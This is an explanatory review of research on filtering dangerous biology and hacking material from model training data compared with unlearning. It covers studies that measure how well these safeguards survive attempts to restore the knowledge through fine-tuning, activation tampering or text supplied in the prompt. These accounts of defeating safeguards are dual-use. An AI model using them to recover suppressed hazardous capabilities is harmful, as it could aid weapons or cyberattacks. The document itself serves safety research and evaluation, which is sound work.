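The pattern had one exception. When O'Brien and colleagues altered the models' activations directly, without changing any parameters, the filtered models improved a good deal on multiple-choice questions, and circuit breaking with adversarial training held up better than filtering. The filtered models didn't improve on fill-in questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the tampering made the models better at taking multiple-choice tests, which would fit the rest of the evidence, but they didn't confirm it.

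### Whether 10,000 steps is enough

In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, O'Brien and colleagues ask whether this much resistance would stop anyone. They concede that 10,000 steps isn't many. Someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the computers, software and skill to run thousands more, which costs very little.

O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle would be data. They infer that good training text on a dangerous subject might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help, because Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 building the WMDP data sets and tests. Truly dangerous text could be harder to get than the stand-in that O'Brien and colleagues used.

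That estimate is rough. The 200,000 dollars also paid for thousands of expert-written exam questions, which an attacker would not need. O'Brien and colleagues took their papers from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, so the main work in assembling this stand-in was choosing the papers. They acknowledge that nobody has measured how the effort of assembling a truly dangerous collection relates to how well a model learns from it. Their case is strongest against people with little data or expertise and weakest against a well-organised group.

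O'Brien and colleagues think filtering is worth doing for closed models as well. Screening prompts and answers blocks most attempts at misuse, but some get through, and a model trained on filtered data then has less to reveal. Tamper resistance also helps a company show that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because long training runs that fail to bring the ability out are more convincing evidence than a refusal or a low test score.

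They also respond to the advantage that Li and colleagues saw in unlearning, which is that a company can keep a full version of the model for approved users. A filtered model can still use biology text that someone puts in its prompt. This is a serious weakness in an open model, but with a closed one, a company could connect the model to a specialist database when a trusted virologist is using it and withhold the database from everyone else. One model could then serve both groups. They didn't test whether a model that looks everything up would serve a virologist as well as one trained on the subject.

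### Facts and tendencies

Filtering seems to work better for some kinds of content than others. Maini and colleagues (2025) filtered toxic and harmful text from a training corpus and found that the resulting model was sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than an unfiltered one. Another team reported a similar result, and both suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

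O'Brien and colleagues tested two models from Maini and colleagues, each with 1.7 billion parameters. Compared with the other model, the filtered one was only slightly harder to fine-tune to comply with harmful requests, and it was much easier to get it to comply by putting examples in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues' tentative explanation is that filtering works on knowledge but not on tendencies. A model can learn precise facts, such as those about a particular virus, only from the few documents that contain them. Rudeness, or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, doesn't depend on particular facts, so a model can pick it up from almost any text. This explanation fits the results so far.

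Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, that any computer security skill the model shows probably comes from its general capabilities and not from targeted training. If so, there may be no small set of training documents whose removal would remove the skill.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching a model false biology instead of just leaving it ignorant. They had a language model rewrite the biology papers with errors, subtle in one version and blatant in another, and added the results to the last stage of training. The false papers slightly slowed relearning on multiple-choice tests. On most other tests, they made no difference or raised the scores, which surprised the researchers. They suspect that the model became familiar enough with the subject to guess better, and that the errors didn't produce a coherent false belief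 because they were introduced separately in each document.

### The limits of the experiment

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is narrow. Their main models all had 6.9 billion parameters, worked only with text, and had not been fine-tuned into chat assistants. Other open models of similar size were more capable. The tests covered only biology, and only proxy knowledge within it. Their attempts to restore the knowledge also don't rule out more effective ones, which they think others would likely find.

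Model size may be the most important of these limits. Larger models learn more from each example, so they might relearn a subject faster or get more out of the few dangerous documents that a filter missed. They might also be better at working out what is missing. Results at 6.9 billion parameters don't establish any of this, and O'Brien and colleagues call for studies of how filtering changes with scale.

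The design is also circular in a way that favours the filter. The filter's word list came from the WMDP papers, its classifier was trained on them, and the test questions were based on some of them. A developer removing a real danger has no benchmark to work back from and has to decide where the subject begins and ends. O'Brien and colleagues say they avoided that problem by targeting the existing benchmark. The same papers were also used for circuit breaking and for the attempts to restore the knowledge, so the circularity affects the absolute scores more than the comparison between methods.

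### What developers say they filter

Filtering is now an established practice among AI companies. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published by the research organisation GovAI in August 2026, surveys defences against the use of AI for mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks. It covers five current practices, two of which act on the model itself, namely filtering before training and the various techniques applied after training. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, lists both filtering and unlearning as examples of common ways to limit what a model knows or can do.

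The companies confirm in their own documents that they do some filtering, but they give little detail. OpenAI, among the more specific, stated in its GPT-4o system card that it used automated classifiers to remove data that could contribute to harm, including material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When it released an open-weight model in August 2025, it reported filtering the training data again, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to the model card quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025).

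OpenAI's later descriptions of its training data are vaguer. The passage on data in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card mentions classifiers that "help prevent or reduce the use of harmful or sensitive content". It gives the example of sexual material involving minors and does not mention weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists "safety filtering before training" alongside routine steps such as removing duplicates.

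Anthropic's description of Claude Sonnet 5.5 is even shorter. On its Transparency Hub, a website with summaries of its models, Anthropic mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification" but doesn't say what the classifiers were meant to detect. Reuters reported that Moonshot, a Chinese company, had curbed the hacking ability of its new Kimi model, K3.1 Pro. Moonshot said it had filtered the training data, and it gave at least some results, though only from its own private benchmarks.

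None of these companies relies on filtering alone. OpenAI's GPT-4o system card described filtering as an additional layer and said that most of the company's effective safety work came after pretraining, because filtering can't deal with harms that depend on context. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5, and didn't assume that any filtering had left the model without dangerous knowledge.

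In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reviewed public statements by developers including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and found none that gave precise details of what data the company had removed, how much and by what method, or how it had judged the result. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that large companies could easily do this kind of research, "and who knows if they do it." Biderman said they keep quiet about pretraining partly to protect themselves from competitors and partly because of copyright.

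Some of the secrecy can be justified. O'Brien and colleagues decided not to publish the documents their filter had removed, because a ready-made collection would save an attacker from having to assemble one. But a company could, as they did, publish the share of text it removed and the model's scores with and without the filter, without helping attackers in this way.

These figures matter because developers now sometimes cite filtering to justify publishing a model's parameters, according to the British AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). The paper calls strict filtering one of the most promising safeguards for open-weight models. Several *Deep Ignorance* researchers work at the same institute, so this assessment isn't entirely independent, and the institute's own new study found that filtering was not necessarily durable in protein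 models. A company that says only that it filtered its data could have removed 8 percent of the documents or less than 1 percent.

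## The case that neither is enough without other safeguards

Filtering and unlearning both change the information in a model's parameters when its training ends. But users can paste documents into a prompt, and many models can search the web, so a model can also work with material that its developer kept out of its parameters. Some researchers therefore think the choice between filtering and unlearning matters less than what a model can do when people use it. They want safeguards that operate during use, such as screening prompts and answers or checking who the user is.

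### Knowledge that returns through the prompt

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "ununlearning" for using the prompt to teach a model something it has unlearned or never learned. Because the definition includes things the model never learned, the argument also applies to filtering, although the paper is mainly about unlearning.

One example is a model that recognises animals by a few simple features. It classes anything with ears, eyes and a tail as a cat, a big, striped cat as a tiger, and a big, striped animal that gallops as a zebra. If a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model still knows about cats, size and stripes, because it needs them for other animals. A user can write in the prompt that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove the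 concept of stripes too, and the model would then have trouble with zebras.

In general terms, let $M$ be the original model, $\hat{M}$ the model after removal and $\hat{X}$ the inputs that call for the removed knowledge. Shumailov and colleagues argue that a user can find a prompt for which

$$\hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X}) \approx M(\hat{X}),$$

so that the changed model answers much as the original did. No unlearning method, they reason, can remove knowledge more thoroughly than never training on it. If a prompt can restore the knowledge even then, imperfect unlearning can only make the problem worse.

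They conclude that developers also have to screen what users ask and what the model answers. They don't expect screening to be reliable either, partly because the danger of a request can depend on its context. Teaching a model that certain subjects are off limits is also a flawed safeguard, because the developer has to foresee the harmful uses and a malicious user can learn from a refusal which ideas are worth pursuing.

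Shumailov and colleagues ran no experiments, and their tiger example is an easy case because a tiger can be defined in one sentence, while virology can't. They also acknowledge that models can't do every task perfectly from a description. Their argument shows that even perfect removal doesn't guarantee protection, but how much protection remains depends on how much information a user has to supply and how well the model can use it.

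### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues tested this on their filtered models. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers in the WMDP forget set. Experts were supposed to know the answers without seeing the papers, while non-experts were supposed to find the questions hard without the abstracts and trivial with them. The models took the test "closed-book", with only the question, and "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt.

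Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well on the open-book version of the test, in which the prompt contained the answer. When O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to the filtered models, the models had trouble answering even these questions. None of the defences the team tested held up against a combination of attacks.

The result contradicts one step in Shumailov and colleagues' reasoning. Circuit breaking removes knowledge imperfectly, but it did better here than filtering, which left the model almost completely ignorant of the subject. This is because circuit breaking disrupts how a model processes the subject, whether the information comes from its parameters or from the prompt, while a filtered model can still read a prompt about the subject normally. Shumailov and colleagues had called for a way to limit a model's reasoning about a subject whatever the prompt contains,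 and circuit breaking is a rough version of that. It would probably also hinder a biologist who wants help with the same abstract for a good reason.

The test measures reading comprehension. It shows that filtering won't stop a model from using a text it is given, and more capable models can do more with a text. It doesn't show that a small filtered model would be of much use to an attacker, because finding an answer in a single paragraph is much easier than planning a project from dozens of papers.

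In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues argued that a person who can search for harmful text can read it without a model, so the model probably adds little. Kyle O'Brien, one of the 2025 paper's two lead authors, withdrew this argument a year later in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong (O'Brien, 2026). O'Brien blames the mistake on thinking too much about the chatbots of summer 2025, and reports getting "tremendous uplift" from a fleet of Claude agents that run experiments day and night, despite already knowing how to code.

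The comparison is loose, because an agent can run a software experiment by itself but usually can't do the laboratory work that biology requires. Still, it undermines an assumption behind both filtering and unlearning, that missing facts are an attacker's main obstacle. A model can also help by working with facts that its user could have looked up.

### Removing data and controlling a capability

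A model may also recover a capability without being given the missing information. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from a capability, which arises from combining many pieces of knowledge and skill. A developer can delete every recipe for lemon tart, but a model that knows how to make pastry and lemon curd may be able to work one out.

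Barez and colleagues describe removal as getting harder in stages. Cancelling the effect of a few identifiable documents is relatively simple. General knowledge is harder to remove because it comes from many documents. Knowledge that is safe with one user and dangerous with another is harder still, and the last stage is abilities that no particular training example produced, such as solving a complex problem by combining language with reasoning. Dangerous capabilities often belong to the harder stages. Barez and colleagues consider privacy the most promising use of unlearning, because a request to delete someone's data concerns specific documents.

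A model that can't reproduce the deleted material may still be able to rebuild the capability, for instance by combining basic programming concepts into a way of attacking software. Barez and colleagues want tests that check for such indirect routes. Most of the tests used to compare filtering with unlearning measure knowledge of individual facts, so they would probably miss these routes.

Removal can also interfere with other safeguards. A model that knows nothing about security flaws may fail to notice them, including in code it writes. So a developer who wants a model to avoid a danger may have to leave in some of the knowledge that makes the danger possible.

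Barez and colleagues conclude that unlearning should be one part of a wider set of safeguards. Their argument applies equally to filtering, because a filtered corpus still contains the harmless parts of a dangerous capability. But the paper is a review, and it doesn't measure how often models rebuild a missing capability from those parts, either during training or while working on a problem. A model may have the parts but be unable to combine them.

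### What policy expects of unlearning

Policymakers have taken an interest in unlearning because it seems to remove only the dangerous parts of a general-purpose model. The interim international report on AI safety for the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, for example, said that unlearning could help remove capabilities that would assist malicious users. Cooper and colleagues, who include computer scientists, lawyers and policy experts, think people with such hopes are confusing several different aims.

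The first confusion is between removing data from a model and suppressing its outputs. If a law requires a company to delete certain training data, stopping the model from repeating that data may not be enough to comply. Conversely, a model retrained without the data may still produce something very similar to it, as in Cooper and colleagues' Spider-Man example. CommonCanvas, an image generator, was meant to learn only from pictures with Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse them. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because the licensed pictures included people's own photographs of the character.

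Filtering by licence left Mickey Mouse in CommonCanvas's training data, so the model didn't have to piece him together from mice and red shorts. The example is therefore weak evidence that models rebuild missing knowledge, and better evidence that it is hard to decide what to remove. A rule strict enough to exclude every trace of him might also have excluded ordinary family photographs. Cooper and colleagues see the same difficulty in chemistry, where some hazards follow from what pupils learn at school, and few people would want a model without that knowledge.

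People also confuse what a model produces with what is done with it. A user who has the rest of a dangerous plan may need only one harmless detail from the model. In drug research, by contrast, a model may suggest a molecule, but only laboratory work and human trials can show whether it is safe to take. In both cases the danger depends on things outside the model, which no change to its training data or parameters can control.

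Cooper and colleagues therefore advise policymakers not to expect a model that can do "everything but X". They compare language models with personal computers, which people can use to commit fraud or to write a play. Nobody has found a way to restrict computers to good purposes without making them much less useful. They suggest that regulators ask whether a company made reasonable efforts, including screening and rules for users, rather than insist on perfect results.

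Requiring reasonable efforts seems sensible, but somebody has to decide which efforts are reasonable. Regulators would need to know how much each safeguard reduces misuse, but companies have published very little about what their filters remove or how well they work.

### Does filtering still add anything?

Critics of filtering have taken the argument about search tools further. Even with a perfect filter that had no side effects, a model could look up what it didn't know, so its developer would have to train it not to use dangerous material or monitor what it did. But a developer who could do this reliably could also stop an unfiltered model from using what it remembered. They conclude that filtering adds no protection whether or not these other controls work.

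This would be a strong objection if controls either always worked or always failed. In practice, they fail some of the time. If screening misses a share $p$ of attempts at misuse, and the model gives real help in a share $q$ of the attempts that get through, then the share that succeeds is

$$s = p\,q.$$

Filtering can lower $q$ because some people can't find the missing material or don't understand it well enough to supply the right part. If half of those who get past the screening give up for this reason, filtering halves the number who succeed. Filtering adds nothing only if screening never fails or the missing material is so easy to supply that $q$ stays the same.

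The benefit is probably smaller than an average user's difficulties would suggest, because a person skilled enough to get past the screening is likely to be good at finding papers too. But when a model has to search, the developer of a closed system can also block certain sources or record suspicious searches, which isn't possible when the model answers from memory.

### Giving trusted users more

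Another reply concerns people with a good reason to use dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a database that only trusted users could access, which would turn the weakness exposed by the open-book test into an advantage. This would work only with a closed model, and the developer would have to decide whom to trust.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes limiting access to sensitive knowledge according to users' verified credentials. A question about a virus may come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning harm, and the words alone don't reveal which. Users can also invent a respectable reason for asking. Under the proposal, experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories by risk and choose a form of verification for each. Basic biology would stay open to everyone, moderately risky material might require an identity check,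 and the riskiest might require an official biosafety certificate. The system would classify each answer as the model produced it and check whether the user had the right credentials.

Wybitul estimates that an identity check would cost less than two dollars per user, and that even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 percent of queries. For comparison, one existing screening system wrongly refuses about 0.5 percent. The inconvenience therefore seems tolerable overall, though it would fall mostly on biologists. Nobody has tested the full proposal. It would link people's identities to their questions and could shut out researchers in countries that don't issue the right certificates.

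Such a system doesn't require filtering, because a developer could put the same checks around a model trained on unfiltered data. Filtering would only be a backup in case the checks failed. A developer could also train separate models for different groups of users, so that the public one lacks the dangerous knowledge altogether. Wybitul considers this robust but impractical, because a company might have to train and maintain dozens of models.

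Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM, a possible way round this that the company developed with AE Studio. GRAM stores each kind of dangerous knowledge in a separate part of the network, which the developer can delete or leave in place. With four such parts, one training run yields 16 possible versions of a model. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

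### Models that nobody can monitor

Users of an open-weight model can avoid all of these controls. O'Brien and colleagues argue that suppressing knowledge after training is plausible only when people must use a model through a service its developer monitors. The critics' objection to filtering depends on the developer controlling what the model does with information it finds by searching, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do. Filtering is one of the few safeguards that still has an effect after release.

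That makes filtering more important for open models, but not sufficient. O'Brien now worries that *Deep Ignorance* painted "a too rosy picture" and that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution. Another forum user argued that companies that advertise their filtering mostly release poor models. O'Brien replied that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was hard to dismiss, and that the headline about its reduced hacking ability omitted how weak the results on the company's private benchmarks seemed. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models improve. A lasting solution would have to prevent an open model both from learning the dangerous subject later and from reasoning about it when a user supplies the text. O'Brien thinks this will take new science, and that scaling up existing techniques won't be enough.

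## Whether a model can infer what was filtered out

The argument that filtering is weaker than unlearning starts from the claim that a model can infer dangerous information from clues in the remaining text. Researchers have tested versions of this claim with harmless material such as city names, coin flips and grammar. Models can draw some of these inferences, but most of the experiments gave them far more help than a filtered model would get.

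### Three ways knowledge can survive a filter

If a filtered model correctly answers a question about the removed subject, the filter may have missed a text that contains the answer. The model may also have pieced the answer together during training from many texts, none of which states it. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, because the evidence is in the training data and not in the prompt. Or the model may have worked out the answer from general knowledge when asked.

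A more accurate filter would catch the missed texts, but it can't prevent inference from harmless texts unless it removes those too. When asked a question, a model reasons using skills that the developer wants to keep. This reasoning may also take many written steps, which a company can monitor if it runs the model itself. Out-of-context reasoning is harder to notice because nobody writes the conclusion down.

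A model can easily seem to have inferred information that it actually learned from texts the filter missed. This has happened with some models meant to be trained only on old books and newspapers. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They removed later text with a classifier that looked for anachronistic word sequences, but talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. A shrewd reader in 1930 might have guessed Roosevelt, then governor of New York, but could hardly have guessed the titles of the laws. The model also had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues attribute such leaks to imperfect filtering, since some modern documents carry the wrong date and some old books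 have modern introductions or footnotes.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, had similar trouble with TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model. They stripped library stamps, web addresses and editors' credits from their scanned books, but still describe removing every leak of modern text as challenging. They also note that fine-tuning on answers written by a modern model can bring back modern knowledge after pretraining. To avoid this, they took their answers from old documents and allowed only words from the source passage and a short list of grammatical words. A developer who filtered biology texts from pretraining would face the same problem if the fine-tuning examples came from an unfiltered model.

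These date filters missed some texts, even though a date is a much sharper boundary than "dangerous biology". A correct answer from a filtered model is therefore poor evidence that the model inferred it, until someone has ruled out that it learned the answer from text the filter missed.

Historical models also give a rough idea of how much a model can infer about what it never read. Luo and colleagues measured several models' loss per byte on descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The historical models had higher loss on events after their cut-off dates, while Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, showed no such jump. For talkie, the rise was especially marked for events of the 1950s and 1960s. These models couldn't predict most of the later twentieth century. But technical knowledge may be easier to infer than history, because much of it follows from principles that a filter would leave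 in, while history depends on accidents.

### Connecting the Dots

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, June 2024) reports the main experiment on inference during training. It tested whether OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could recover censored knowledge from hints scattered across their training documents. The tests used harmless facts.

In their formal definition, $z$ is a hidden fact, chosen from a set $Z$ of possible facts. One process, $\varphi_T$, produces training documents that depend on $z$, and another, $\varphi_E$, produces test questions:

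$$d_1,\dots,d_n \sim \varphi_T(z), \qquad q_1,\dots,q_m \sim \varphi_E(z).$$

Each document gives a little information about $z$, but none states it. The questions take a different form from the documents, and the model can answer them well only if it has learned $z$. The prompt contains none of the documents.

Weak clues can add up to a firm conclusion. If the documents are independent of each other once $z$ is fixed, an ideal reasoner would judge each possible value of $z$ by

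$$P(z \mid d_1,\dots,d_n) \propto P(z)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(d_i \mid z).$$

A document that fits one value only slightly better than another barely changes the odds, but thousands of such documents can make clear which value is correct. Training doesn't calculate these odds explicitly, but the experiments tested whether it has a similar effect.

#### The unnamed cities

Treutlein and colleagues replaced the names of five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) with codes such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 statements, 5,045 per city, that gave the coded city's distance or compass direction from known cities. One statement gave the distance between City 50337 and Sydney as about 16,900 kilometres.

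The distance from Sydney alone places the city somewhere on a huge circle around Sydney. A distance from a second known city usually narrows this to the two points where the circles cross, and a third distance determines which one is right. The model also has to know where the other cities are, which it learned in pretraining. To make the task harder, Treutlein and colleagues used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away and added random errors to the distances.

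Treutlein and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-3.5, varying the codes, wording and order of the data. When asked which city a code stood for, the models gave the right name 56 percent of the time on average. They could also use the answer. When asked to choose between a dish from the hidden city's country and dishes from neighbouring countries, they assigned the right dish an average probability of 57 percent. The models had not been trained on either kind of question, and they answered without writing out any reasoning.

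The models had learned the geography only roughly. Their estimates for distant cities they hadn't seen in training were off by 283 kilometres on average. They did worse on nearby cities, probably because they had never been trained to give short distances.

Treutlein and colleagues also placed up to 200 of the training documents in the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5, again without letting it reason in writing. It essentially failed to identify the cities. This suggests that the fine-tuned models had inferred the cities during training, since a model that couldn't combine the clues in its prompt was unlikely to recall and combine them from memory. The comparison is limited because the researchers chose tasks that suited fine-tuning and did not try to improve the prompting.

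#### Functions, coins and parity

In another task, the models saw inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions, each named by a random string of letters. The training data never described a function, yet the models could write a correct definition for most of the simple ones, such as adding 14. They could also work backwards from an output to its input. They had more trouble with functions that combined multiplication and addition. The models also learned less familiar functions, such as adding 883.

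The coin task tested whether a model could combine many noisy observations. Each document recorded a single flip of a biased coin, and one test was to distinguish a coin that landed heads 70 percent of the time from one that landed heads 80 percent of the time. A single head is only 8/7 times as likely from the second coin, so even an ideal reasoner needs at least 122 flips to be 90 percent confident. The models often gave the wrong bias when asked, but those trained on the 80 percent coin tended to give that answer a higher probability. The researchers could use these probabilities to tell which coin a model had seen for 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all eight copies of GPT-4.

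In the parity task, the hidden facts were the values of several variables, each 0 or 1. The documents included only whether the sum of some of the variables was odd or even. If the sum of three variables is odd, each is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the model has to combine several statements to learn anything about one variable. GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80 percent. Treutlein and colleagues obtained similar results on this task with Llama 3, an open-weight model.

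Names such as "City 50337" gave the models a label to connect each fact to, and real clues may not have one. So in a fifth task, the researchers mixed examples of two unnamed functions and later asked the model which two of five possible functions it had seen. GPT-3.5 beat the baseline but did poorly overall.

#### What the comparison with GPT-4 suggests

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both. On the task about cities, its distance estimates were also more accurate, with an error of about 180 kilometres instead of 280. On the other three tasks, it predicted the training data no better than GPT-3.5, so a closer fit to that data can't explain its advantage there. They concluded that this kind of inference may improve as models grow, but were cautious because OpenAI might have built or fine-tuned the two models differently.

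*Connecting the Dots* describes the models of 2024 as "unlikely to exhibit this ability in safety-relevant contexts", where the inferences would have to be much more complex. Even on simple tasks, the models' results were unreliable, varying between runs and with the wording of the prompt. That assessment was of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and current models are far more capable. The paper therefore shows that the inference in the 2024 footnote is possible, but not how often a filtered model would make it.

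### Why fine-tuning is an easier test

A model pretrained on a filtered corpus would have to infer the missing information from a few relevant documents among hundreds of millions. The models in *Connecting the Dots* were trained only on relevant documents, thousands for each city. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that the irrelevant documents in a real corpus could make inference harder, but add that the corpus's variety could also help, since it might offer several kinds of evidence for the same fact.

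A more important difference may be that GPT-3.5 already knew about Paris, including its location and food. It only had to work out that City 50337 was Paris. If a filter had removed everything about Paris, the model could still have worked out the city's position from the distances, but not its name or what people eat there.

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) offer evidence that fine-tuning in these experiments often works by pointing the model to a concept it already has. They repeated the city and function tasks on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and studied models trained to make risky or safe choices. They fine-tuned the model by adding an adapter to one layer, then compared what the adapter added to the activations for different texts.

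In almost every case, the additions lay along the same line, even when one text came from the training task and the other described the Battle of Trafalgar. In effect, the adapter had learned to add one fixed vector $v$ to the activations $h$:

$$h \mapsto h + v.$$

Wang and colleagues then trained such a vector directly, without an adapter. For the cities and functions, they added it only where the code name appeared. This worked about as well as the adapter or better. They suggest that the model already represents the hidden concept and uses it for many purposes, so a single vector that steers the model towards it improves answers to many kinds of questions. This would explain why a model trained only on distances can answer questions about food.

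They present this as a loose hypothesis, and some of their results don't fit it neatly. The learned vector for a hidden function was very different from the obvious candidate, which is the difference between the model's activations for the code name and for the function's real name. Adapters on every layer produced almost no out-of-context reasoning on the city and function tasks, even though they gave the model more capacity to learn. Still, if the hypothesis is broadly right, these experiments mostly show models recognising something familiar, which is less than a filtered model would need to do.

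Later work with a stronger model gave mixed results. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always replied in German, Albatross gave only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl used words that began with vowels. The training data contained 300 questions and answers about each chatbot but no examples of its replies. The researchers then put example replies in the prompt, as if the model had written them, and asked the model its name.

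Only GPT-4o reliably connected the replies to the chatbot's name, and only for Pangolin. GPT-4o became less likely to call itself Axolotl after being shown replies full of words beginning with vowels. The models were better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot. In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in stages on replies with more and more words beginning with vowels. It adopted this behaviour more strongly if it had already been trained on the description of Axolotl.

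This test required a model to combine a clue in the prompt with a fact from training, as it might when a user supplies part of a missing subject. The training data stated the facts outright, which should have made the task easier. A model that has trouble matching an obvious habit to a description it was trained on 300 times would probably have more trouble with clues that nobody designed. But the test covered only two models from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

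### Clues in a pretraining corpus

Linguists have used filtered training data to test whether a model can learn a grammatical rule without seeing examples of it. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes a method called Filtered Corpus Training, in which researchers remove every sentence with a given construction, train a new model on the rest, and test whether it can tell correct uses of that construction from incorrect ones. One filter removed sentences such as "The dogs in the garden are asleep", where a phrase stands between the subject and the verb. Models trained without a construction judged it nearly as well as models trained on the full corpus, so they must have learned the rule from other sentences.

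Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, went further and tried to find those other sentences. They trained small models of about 67 million parameters from scratch on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia, then estimated how much each sentence had contributed to 15 grammatical abilities. Removing sentence $i$ and retraining should change an ability score $f$ by roughly

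$$\frac{1}{N}\,(\nabla f)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i.$$

Here $N$ is the number of sentences. The vector $\nabla \ell_i$ describes how the loss on the sentence changes with the model's parameters, and $\nabla f$ does the same for the ability score. $H$ measures how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained parameters. The formula is an approximation for a real network, so Dai and colleagues used it to rank the sentences and then checked the ranking by retraining.

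For each ability, they ranked sentences by influence, leaving out direct examples, and took the top 60,000, about 2.5 percent of the corpus. They then trained one model without these sentences and another without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. Accuracy fell further without the influential sentences for all 15 abilities and in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences that supported a different ability usually made very little difference.

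The influential sentences often shared part of the construction's structure, but not especially its words. Removing the 60,000 sentences whose vocabulary was closest to the test questions hurt performance less than removing the influential ones. If the same is true of clues to dangerous knowledge, a filter built on a list of technical terms, like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, would leave most of those clues in the corpus.

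Dai and colleagues left the direct examples in the corpus when they retrained, so their experiment shows that indirect evidence contributes to an ability, while Filtered Corpus Training shows that it can be enough by itself. Both studies deal with grammar, which is unusually favourable to this kind of inference because almost every sentence follows grammatical rules and one rule often resembles another. The details of a laboratory method, by contrast, appear in few texts, and sentences on other subjects may contain no clues to them.

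The best evidence on technical knowledge, however, suggests that models infer little of what was filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues' strictly filtered models had read a great deal of ordinary biology, yet they scored at chance on fill-in biology questions, so the test didn't detect much inference. But the models were small, and the test mostly covered facts, which may be harder to infer than general principles.

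A model that can't infer something may still need relatively few examples to learn it. *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) tested whether models about the size of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could discover the number zero from arithmetic that didn't include it. The models couldn't do this at test time, whether or not they had been pretrained on language. But they improved greatly after tens or hundreds of examples, and those pretrained on language needed about half as many. A few pages that a filter misses may therefore teach a model more if it has already been trained on the surrounding subject.

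### Reasoning when someone asks

Filtering is least effective against answers that a model works out while responding. Levine and colleagues tested a harmless case by asking models trained only on historical text to write Python, which was created decades after that text ended. The prompt included a few example programs, and each model had 100 attempts at each problem. The models did far worse than matching models trained on the modern web, but they improved slowly and steadily with scale.

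All their correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example. One prompt included a function that encoded messages by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. That required some understanding of how to reverse an operation, but the prompt supplied nearly everything else.

Levine and colleagues want to know whether such models could come up with inventions made after their cut-off dates, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935. They also repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. If a model could do this, it would be very hard to keep it ignorant by filtering, because it could work out the missing science from what came before.

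### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot published a rare comparison of a large model trained with and without a dangerous kind of data. The model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as later stages of training grew. The company traced this partly to security material in the data for mid-training, a stage after the main pretraining. The other source was security tasks in reinforcement learning, where training rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. Moonshot removed the security data from both stages but kept the general programming tasks.

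Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that a version trained without these cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The released model solved 81 percent, and Kimi K3 solved 33.3 percent.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data removed | 81.0% |
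| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% |

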